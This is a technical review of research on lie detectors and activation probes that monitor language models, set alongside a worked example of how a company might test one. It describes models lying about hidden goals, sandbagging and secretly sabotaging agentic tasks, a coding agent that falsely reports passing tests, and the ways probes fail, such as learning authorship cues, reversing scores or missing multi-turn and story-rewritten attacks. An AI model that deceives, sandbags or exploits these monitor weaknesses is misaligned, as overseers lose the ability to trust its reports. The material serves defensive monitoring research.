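| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
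|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on simple facts under honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The models told all of these lies themselves, so a good score on one set of on-policy lies does not guarantee a good score on another. Part of the loss comes from badly placed thresholds. The first probe still ranked trained lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance at the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary instructions and answers.

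A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed what the lying model believed.

Cooney and colleagues gave the gender secret to the original models as a system prompt to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of subject matter. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on these prompted versions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop in accuracy. The other two detectors were near chance on the prompted versions too, which suggests that they could not detect lies about this kind of secret even without fine-tuning.

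### On-policy lies in Anthropic's study

In the Anthropic study, Hopkins and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on off-policy lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in their 12 settings. For each example, they asked the model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case using the correct answer and other background information.

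The review changed about 25% of the labels. The worst category was self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently because the prompt presents it as the model's own. In that category, 46% of labels were unstable. One cause is that a hint can randomly flip an answer the model is unsure of. A researcher who counts every change towards the user's opinion as a lie will mislabel some of these random flips. Even the reviewed labels are uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples they compared, but on only six of the ten examples from games.

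Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors instead of training probes. The models learned to answer "Did you lie?" about a transcript with a single letter, using about 5,000 examples for each split of the data. They were trained on half of the lie types and tested on all of them. On the types included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with only a simple prompt.

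Whether the detector transferred to a new type of lie depended on how similar the lies looked. Training on lies in which a model denied being able to handle ASCII text helped the detector catch deliberately weak chess moves, which also involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and almost no training data helped with sandbagging except other examples of sandbagging. Mixing more types of lies into the training data did not improve transfer. Most of the gain from training came from the first 400 examples.

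Hopkins and colleagues suggest that reflexes and changed beliefs explain some of this. They add a third possibility, that the model lacks information about what influenced its answer. In one setting, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. The researchers then put the star on a wrong answer, and the model picks it and defends it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star. If the part of the model that writes the defence has no information about the star's influence, the model is not concealing anything, and training cannot teach it to report that influence. Asking about "the assistant" in the third person worked better than asking "did you lie?", which fits this explanation but could also mean that the models were staying in character.

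The study shows that on-policy training data is not enough for a detector to generalise. The researchers also added some existing off-policy datasets to try to improve transfer, but they did not report a comparison of on-policy and off-policy data, so the study does not show how a detector would have done if trained on off-policy data instead.

### How FIBS hides the label from simple cues

FIBS, the dataset behind *Telling FIBS*, takes the opposite approach, since its conversations are almost all off-policy for the models Hollinsworth and colleagues probed. About 76% of them come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The label describes the final reply:

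| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Final reply is |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | True |
| True | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | True |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the truth of the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own. The author of the first answer doesn't predict it either, as long as true and false replies follow each author's answers equally often. The probe has to use something that depends on both the first answer and the reply. A linear probe cannot combine two separate features in this way, so it can succeed only if the model already represents whether the reply fits the first answer.

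Another 18% of the conversations come from families in which various models wrote the lies, in deception games, under pressure or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. A probe trained on these could learn to recognise text that a model had freely generated instead of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy conversations to these families, which removes this cue if the lies and the honest replies contain the same mix of generated and scripted text.

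Lie detectors, at least those that use text, can learn to tell models apart instead of detecting deception. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested a text-based sandbagging detector. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when the same model wrote both. It could also tell two models apart when both were honest.

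FIBS has equal numbers of true and false final replies, and the researchers controlled for conversation length and the number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, taking Claude Fable 5's verdicts as correct. The revision rate in the Anthropic study is much higher, partly because it is harder to establish beliefs that the conversation does not reveal.

### Turning an action into a statement

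Most sabotage is an action, so a probe for false statements has nothing to score until the agent says something about it. The prefilled answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues add after each tool call supply that statement. When the question is whether the agent did anything the user had not requested, "No." is false after a step of sabotage and true after an honest step, while "Yes." is the reverse. The contrast score is

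contrast = s("No.") − s("Yes.")

where s is the probe's score for the conversation ending in that answer.

In an invented example, a false answer scores 1 and a true one −1, but any answer in a conversation about passwords scores 2 higher. After sabotage in an ordinary conversation, "No." scores 1. After an honest step in a conversation about passwords, "No." also scores −1 + 2 = 1, so its score alone cannot separate the two cases. "Yes." scores −1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Subtracting the "Yes." score from the "No." score gives 2 for the sabotage and −2 for the honest step, because the effect of the subject cancels out. Any effect of who wrote the answer also cancels out, because the operator supplies the same two answers every time.

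Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. The researchers set these thresholds using the harmless steps in the test data, so an operator who has to choose a threshold in advance may get worse results.

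The agents wrote these transcripts themselves, so the test supports training probes off-policy for use on-policy. However, if the instruction to pursue the second goal remains in the context, it could give a probe a cue that would be missing from a spontaneous attempt. The scoring limits this advantage by counting an instructed agent's steps as harmless until its first act of sabotage.

Performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising as the researchers increased the training data from 3,000 conversations to all 152,980 available.

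### Hidden goals and the weak case

The probes also detected many introspective lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each organism denied both goals it had and goals it did not have, and the probe had to separate the false denials from the true ones. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

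The AUROC was only 0.63 on the model organism that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when someone just asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they included an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation.

Their explanation is plausible because the researchers removed the model's reasoning before the probe scored its denials. They had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the goal, so they may have deleted the text that led the model to represent that goal. Strictly speaking, the shorter context also makes the denials off-policy.

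However, the rise to 0.93 is weaker support than it seems, because the lie is no longer purely introspective once the conversation contains an example of the behaviour. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, which Cooney and colleagues discuss in general terms, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection. If researchers treat a probe's low score as evidence that a model organism lacks the belief, that organism can never count against the probe.

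One of the five organisms with high scores promotes the fictional cloud company to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. The probe separated its false denials to enterprise customers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is dealing with a free user. An auditor who tested the model only with free users could wrongly clear it.

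### Why the two studies do not simply conflict

At first sight, on-policy data failed in the Anthropic study and off-policy data succeeded in FIBS. But the studies differ in almost everything else.

| | Anthropic study | FIBS |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The model itself, fine-tuned to answer "Did you lie?" | A separate probe on an unchanged model's activations |
| Training data | About 5,000 examples from half of the lie types | 152,980 conversations in 28 families |
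| Evidence for the label | The model contradicts its own neutral answer | Mostly visible in the conversation |
| Main test | Lie types left out of training | Agents that follow a secret instruction |

The fine-tuned models had to report on themselves, and a model may be unable to put into words what a probe could find in its activations. The breadth of the training data is another likely reason. A detector trained on a few settings can do well by learning what the lies in each one look like, while 28 families with balanced labels leave fewer such shortcuts. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining lie types did not help, but they had far fewer examples and combinations.

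The two studies also differ in what they try to detect. Text monitors reached 0.977 on SHADE-Arena, so most of the evidence there must be visible in the agent's actions, whereas much of the Anthropic data concerns what a model privately knew about chess or trivia. The results are closer where the targets overlap, with both studies doing worst on sandbagging.

To isolate the effect of the training data's source, a researcher would have to train one version of the same detector on each kind of response, using the same prompts and equal numbers of responses, and test both versions on the model's own lies. Neither study includes this comparison in its main results.

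### A matched comparison in preference training

An earlier FAR.AI paper, also led by Hollinsworth, comes closer. It studies SOLiD, which uses a lie detector while preparing a model's training data. In preference training, a labeller compares two responses and the model learns to produce responses like the preferred one. A cheap labeller may believe a plausible lie, so SOLiD sends responses that the detector flags to a more expensive and reliable one. In the paper's simulation, labellers prefer a lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the detector misses it and about 12% of the time when the detector flags it.

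The standard version uses DolusChat, a set of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response that people or other models wrote. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model being trained write both responses to the same prompts. They varied the source of the responses independently for training the detector and training the model. The table compares how often the detector wrongly flagged honest responses when set to catch a given share of lies.

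| Detector trained on | Responses it had to judge | Honest responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written | Pre-written | Fewest, on both the 8B and the 70B model |
| Pre-written | The model's own | Most; over half on the 8B model when recall had to be high |
| The model's own | Pre-written | Far more on the 70B model than on the 8B model |
| The model's own | The model's own | Few on the 70B model, up to a recall of 90% |

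A developer who tested the detector only on pre-written responses would expect few false alarms, but the detector could wrongly flag half of all honest responses. Resetting the threshold would not fix this. The comparison already holds recall constant, so the extra false alarms mean the detector had become worse at telling lies from honest answers.

Although the prompts are the same, the two sets of responses differ in more than who wrote them. The pre-written ones are shorter, and the model wrote its own lies with special prompts. The researchers also rescaled every activation feature separately for the pre-written data, but used a single scale for the other detectors, which they considered important when training and test data differ. Rescaling each feature separately may have made the detector trained on pre-written responses more fragile, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because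 a detector trained on the 70B model's own responses also did badly on pre-written ones.

The extra false alarms did not clearly make the trained models less honest. On the 70B model, all four combinations led to similar rates of undetected lies. On the 8B model, training on pre-written responses produced more honest models whichever detector the researchers used. The main drawback of a mismatched detector was therefore that it would send honest responses to the expensive labeller unnecessarily.

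Detectors also raised more false alarms when the subject of the lies changed but the responses stayed off-policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the DolusChat detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest DolusChat responses on Llama and 1.9% on Qwen. Detectors trained on MASK flagged 3.7% on Llama and between 43% and 67% on Qwen.

### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

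Other experiments confirm that probes often fail on new kinds of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used off-policy training data in which the label cannot be inferred from the statement alone. They placed the same factual statement after a prompt asking for honesty and after one asking for deception, then trained a probe to tell which prompt preceded it. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe was not trained on the word that made the statement true or false.

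On ten sets of lies and honest answers that Gemma-2-9B wrote itself, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 where a prompt had told the model to convince the user of something false, an instruction much like the one in its training prompt. On a part of MASK where the model is pressured to contradict known facts, it scored 0.374, while a probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements, which the model had not written, accounted for 2.5%.

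Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore separate lies from honest answers within each dataset, although such a probe may rely on features specific to that dataset.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of lies by open models, was built to expose this problem. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. To establish what a model believes, the benchmark asks it the same question several times without pressure to lie. EleutherAI describes this method in a retrospective on a lie-detection competition that adopted the same definition. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of one part, which asks a question about a virus and says that a correct answer will help the user build a weapon. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan,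 which suggests that it was not trying to fool the user. The benchmark now uses milder prompts.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added DolusChat to the training data and tested probes on four parts of the benchmark. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a linear probe on one of the deeper layers reached an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about its identity. Its AUROC was 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous, so it usually scored those lies below the honest answers. A probe trained on half of those examples, with a follow-up question, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the other half.

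Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to treat refusals as honest, since they usually are. A false denial of dangerous knowledge resembles a refusal, so such a probe would produce the same reversal.

A test on five small Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, also found reversals. It used three datasets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses in both the training and test data, so all of them were off-policy for the small models. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, but the overall average was 0.468 when they were tested on a different one. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging.

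Reversing those scores would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know the scores were backwards. The difference in format may explain some of the failure, because the role-play answers are free text and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests it had found an easier cue than deception.

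## How to test a monitor when real examples are few

A developer with only a few real cases can still learn a lot about a monitor, but must plan the test around them. In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent that completes 2,000 tasks a day and ends each one by telling the user whether the program's tests passed. Engineers rechecked 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and found 20 in which the agent said the tests had passed when they had not. The company wants a probe that catches these false reports.

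| Step | Error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define the behaviour and the unit to score | Training and test labels that mean different things | Some bad behaviour falls outside the definition |
| Record each response's author and context | Off-policy text that passes for on-policy | Storage, and private user data to protect |
| Fill as many of the four train/test combinations as possible | Mistaking a score on substitute text for a score on the agent | Real cases used to train a probe cannot also test it |
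| Balance authors across labels | A probe that detects who wrote a report | Every author has to supply harmless examples too |
| Compare with a text-only classifier and an author probe | Crediting the activations with what the wording gives away | Two more classifiers to train |
| Set the threshold on the agent's own harmless reports | A false-alarm rate that changes in deployment | People have to read the highest-scoring reports |
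| Give recall with an interval | Reading too much into a few cases | A less impressive result |

### Defining the target and keeping records

The company calls a report false if the agent reports that all the tests passed, but the transcript contains no complete, successful test run after the last code change. An engineer can check this in a few minutes without knowing what the agent believed. The definition includes honest mistakes but excludes reports that leave out a failure without claiming that all the tests passed. The company counts missed cases and false alarms per task, so the two rates use the same unit.

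For every report, the company records the author, the prompt the author received, the prompt under which the probe scores the report, and the exact tokens. Its first dataset looks like this:

| Author | False reports | Accurate reports | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in normal use | 20 | 6,000 | Yes |
| The agent, following an instruction to claim a pass that the company then deleted | 300 | 0 | No |
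| Another model | 300 | 0 | No |
| Engineers | 50 | 0 | No |

The records should also include the format of each response and the tokens that the probe averages over. Both affected the AUROC in a follow-up to the five-model experiment in which role-play probes ranked sandbagging backwards. The follow-up replaced each of 912 honest and sandbagging responses with a template sentence that stated only the chosen answer. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 for a probe that averaged over the last four tokens.

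The template also deleted the model's reasoning, so formatting may not be the cause. None of the four scores is good, either. But two researchers who averaged over different tokens would have reported opposite effects of the same edit.

### Filling the four combinations

The company trains one probe on the 650 off-policy false reports and tests it on the 20 real ones. It also cross-validates on the real cases, training a probe on 16 and testing it on the other four, and repeats this until every case has been tested once. In this first round, all the accurate reports come from the agent.

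| AUROC | Tested on off-policy false reports | Tested on the agent's false reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on off-policy false reports** | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| **Trained on the agent's false reports** | 0.85 | 0.88 |

If the company had run only the off-policy test, it would have deployed a poor probe. In the right-hand column, the probe trained on 16 positives scores higher than the one trained on 650. It would normally score lower, so this suggests a fault in the off-policy data rather than a shortage of it.

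For some targets, researchers have plenty of existing text that wasn't written to test monitors. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, using user messages written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six existing datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical notes and tool-use transcripts. Two datasets had no development examples, so the researchers could not tune anything on them.

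The probes' recall of 43% at a 1% false-positive rate may still overstate how well they would do on ordinary traffic, because the test sets contain no borderline cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by learning quirks in how GPT-4o labels stakes. However, people who checked samples largely agreed with the labels.

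### Balancing authors and running the baselines

In the company's first dataset, the agent wrote all the accurate reports in normal use and every off-policy report was false, so authorship predicted the label. The company can remove this link with little work because the same sentence may be false after one test run and accurate after another. It uses each of the 650 off-policy reports twice, once in a transcript where the tests failed and once in an edited copy where they passed. The reports under both labels then have the same authors, wording and length, so the probe has to compare the report with the test run, much as FIBS's balanced rows require it to compare a reply with an earlier answer.

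This works only if the label depends on the context. For a target such as advice on theft, each author would have to write both harmful and harmless answers. The company also has to leave the agent's 6,000 accurate reports out of the training data, because adding them would restore the link between author and label. It therefore loses the benefit that Tyagi and Heimersheim found in training on every available negative.

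Pairing examples by topic does not balance them by author. In most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies, each prompt comes with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores 0.5. But in one of these sets, every harmless reply is a refusal made from a template, so a probe could do well by recognising the template.

The company next trains a classifier on the word counts of the final reports, an idea similar to PARALLAX's text baseline. On the first dataset it has an AUROC of 0.97, so the wording alone is nearly enough to predict the label. On the balanced dataset it has to score 0.5, because each report appears under both labels. In the template experiment, an even simpler baseline that used only each item's source question set had an AUROC of 0.946.

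A language model that checks the whole transcript is a stronger baseline. If it catches the same 20 cases, the activations may add no information to the text, although the probe could still be worth using because it needs so little computation. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best language-model monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while their probe caught 43%. But the probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation of monitors with similar overall accuracy.

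The company tests whether the activations reveal the author by training a probe to separate the agent's accurate reports from those of the other authors. All the reports are accurate, so the probe can't use the behaviour to separate them. It scores 0.96, which shows that the activations reveal the author, but the behaviour probe may not use that information. To check, the company compares the behaviour probe's scores on the same two groups. The original probe ranks the other authors' accurate reports above the agent's with an AUROC of 0.93. The probe trained on balanced data scores 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected if authorship made no difference. This new probe detects the behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95 on off-policy reports and 0.93 on the agent's own.

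### How much variety the training data need

A report that the tests passed can be false because they failed, crashed, never ran, or ran only before the last change to the code. The company has to decide how many examples of each kind to generate.

Checkervarty measured how much data probes need for three targets: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each target had four or six kinds of test conversation. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations and fitted a curve to the results:

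A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples needed for half the total improvement.

| Target | Half-gain size, training on the tested kind only | Half-gain size, training on a mixture | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on others |
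|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 0.86 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 11 | 117 | 0.80 |

Probes learn a single kind of conversation about equally easily for all three targets. Instruction following needs much more data overall because examples of one kind help little with the others. For example, a probe that has learned to recognise unjustified refusals may not recognise a response that answers the previous question instead of the current one. For high-stakes situations, training on one kind is nearly enough to cover the rest, so extra variety adds little.

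When the kinds of conversation differ this much, more data from a general prompt may not help. With Llama-3.3-70B as the writer, increasing the number of instruction-following conversations from 80 to 590 lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding a description of the kinds of conversation in the test to the prompt raised the AUROC at 590 examples by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four writers.

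Checkervarty suggests estimating how much more data a mixture needs than a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. If T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R is 1. If T is 0.5, training on one kind does not help a probe detect the others, and R equals K. The company has four kinds and measures T = 0.75 on its generated reports, so R is 2.5. If one kind has a half-gain size of 10, the mixture needs about 10 × 2.5 = 25 examples for half the improvement, and several times that to get close to its best score.

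The company can make this estimate before it has any real cases, but the estimate is rough. It was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets when the training examples were real, and for 8 of 13 when they were generated. It also cannot account for kinds of false report that nobody at the company has thought of.

### Selecting components that transfer

If a probe still relies on cues from its training data, the developer can restrict which parts of the activations it uses. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They took the first 100 components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on role-play responses, trained probes on different subsets of those components, and tested the probes on other kinds of deception.

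| Training data and components | AUROC, false reports about insider trading | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, about 15 components chosen with labelled test-domain examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| The test domain itself, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that role-play data can train a good probe for the other domains if the probe uses the right components. Finding those components took labelled examples from those domains. If the company used its 20 real cases for this, a search over 100 components could easily overfit to so few examples, and none would be left for testing.

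Selecting components with the language model required no such examples. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave the model the role-play responses with the highest and lowest values, and asked it to describe the difference and rate how well that difference would carry over to other settings. They kept the components with the top rating in two separate runs. Using these components closed 78% of the gap to the third row for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. Using the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full activations.

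The company could try the language-model method with little effort, then check the result on its real cases. The evidence so far comes from one layer of one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the method removes authorship cues in particular.

### Paraphrasing every response

Roger suggests probing paraphrases, which changes the text instead of the probe. If the same paraphraser rewrites every prompt and response, in training and in deployment, the engineers' and the agent's reports will be more similar in style. Cues that depend on style, or on how unlikely the agent would be to produce the wording, should then become weaker.

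Paraphrasing would not change the content of the engineers' false reports, so if they are more blatant than the agent's, they will remain so. If the context contains no reason to lie, paraphrasing would not add one.

Paraphrasing could also erase the evidence. If the agent writes "there are no test failures to report" because it never ran the tests, a paraphraser might change this evasion into a false claim, such as "all the tests passed". A paraphraser that rewrites code might remove the security hole that the monitor was meant to find. The company could at least measure the benefit of paraphrasing by retraining its author probe on paraphrased reports. If the AUROC stayed near 0.96, paraphrasing would have left the cue in place.

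*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to date. The researchers gave four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters stories from people who asked whether they had been in the wrong, along with a hint towards one answer. A monitor then predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the conversation ended, so it did not alter the conversation's activations. The researchers trained and tested a separate monitor on each version of the conversations.

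| Version of the conversation | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words, all inside one user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words, after a system prompt that calls the conversation a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased prompt, same answer | 0.87–0.91 |

Replaying the same words in a different format lowered the score by only about 0.01, so most of the drop came from changing the words. The paraphrase monitors also did worse than a baseline that only compared the probabilities the model had given to the two possible answers. That baseline scored 0.92 to 0.96.

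The loss might be smaller for false test reports, because careful paraphrasing should preserve a conflict between a report and a test run. Whether a hint changes a model's answer can depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Oldfield and colleagues also paraphrased only the input, because each answer was a single token. More importantly, their monitors learned from the model's own behaviour in every condition, so the experiment measures a loss from paraphrasing but doesn't test whether paraphrasing improves transfer from invented misconduct to real misconduct, as Roger hoped. That benefit still appears to be untested.

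### Setting the threshold

The company's reviewers can check about 20 false alarms a day, or 1% of tasks. To set the threshold, the company takes 3,000 of the agent's ordinary reports from one week and finds the score that only 30 of them exceed. It then tests this threshold on 3,000 reports from the following week, and 34 exceed it. The 95% interval for a measured rate of 1% runs from about 0.7% to 1.4% with 3,000 reports, but would run from about 0.3% to 2.9% with 300.

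Engineers also read the 30 highest-scoring reports and find two false ones nobody had noticed. These can go into the training data for the next probe but must not count towards this probe's recall, because this probe selected them.

Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, counting the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The validation data contained only short prompts, and some probes' thresholds did not work well on long ones. One design flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. It based its score on the highest-scoring tokens, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens is far more likely to contain some high-scoring tokens than a short one.

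The researchers selected another probe, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares it with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same text.

| Error | Selected probe | Linear probe on the mean | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Flags ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
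| Flags harmless multi-turn conversations about security | 11% | 8% | 20% |
| Misses attacks in long prompts | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 26% | 63% | 14% |
| Misses attacks with known jailbreaks | 2% | 70% | 9% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 42% | 48% | 21% |

The new design largely solved the problem of long prompts without any long training examples, but not the problem of multi-turn attacks or attacks rewritten as stories. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help the probes detect them. The multi-turn false-alarm rates are imprecise because, judging by the reported percentages, they appear to come from a test set of 61 conversations. All of these probes monitor user prompts, so the results do not show how well a probe would detect misconduct in Gemini's own responses.

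### Reporting recall on 20 cases

At the chosen threshold, the company's probe catches 18 of the 20 real cases. The usual formula for a 95% interval, 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/20), gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a probe catches 18 of 20 real examples, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 70% to 97%. Even if it had caught all 20, the lower end would have been 84%. If it had caught 180 of 200, the interval would be 85% to 93%.

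The random check of 10,000 tasks found false reports at a rate of 0.2%, or about four a day. The probe would catch 2.8 to 3.9 of these a day and raise about 20 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven would be real.

The interval is valid only if the 20 cases are independent and the engineers found them without the probe's help. If ten came from one user's project, the uncertainty would be larger than the interval shows. If the cases had come from user complaints instead of a random check, they would over-represent false reports that caused visible trouble, and those reports may also be easier to detect.

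The company also has to choose its probe before testing it on these cases. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and picked the probe that did best on validation data. For an ordinary attention probe, the one they picked had a weighted test error of 0.035. The lowest test error among the 100 was 0.018, so a researcher who chose using the test set would have reported about half the error. With only 20 cases, chance differences between probes are larger, and it is more tempting to pick a probe that catches 19 by luck.

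### When the company retrains the agent

An update to the agent makes the company's data out of date because the new version computes different activations for the same text and also writes different text.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured the change in activations by training linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updating the models in 12 ways and testing the old probes on the same prompts. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices lowered it by that much in 43–54%. The 2,520 comparisons include many versions of the same few probes, so the results are less certain than that number suggests.

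Large drops were much more common for some targets than for others. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had large drops, compared with only 8% of those that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Recall at a strict threshold could also fall sharply when AUROC changed little. For high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

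The information usually remained in the activations, but in a different direction. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. With this map, the old probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. That is a lenient criterion, but probes for harmful prompts and personal information recovered almost all of the loss.

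Such a map cannot correct for changes in what the agent writes. Duan's main tests used fixed prompts, so this problem did not arise. The company can run its 20 old cases through the new agent to get current activations, but the reports are now off-policy and may include kinds of report that the new agent no longer writes.

The company can reset its threshold within days, but finding new false reports takes longer. To find them faster, it can remove the final report from each of the 20 old transcripts and have the new agent write that report 50 times. If 6% of the 1,000 new reports are false, the company has 60 false reports that the new agent wrote. They come from only 20 tasks, though, and the old agent wrote the earlier steps, so the company should still recheck a random sample of the new agent's work.
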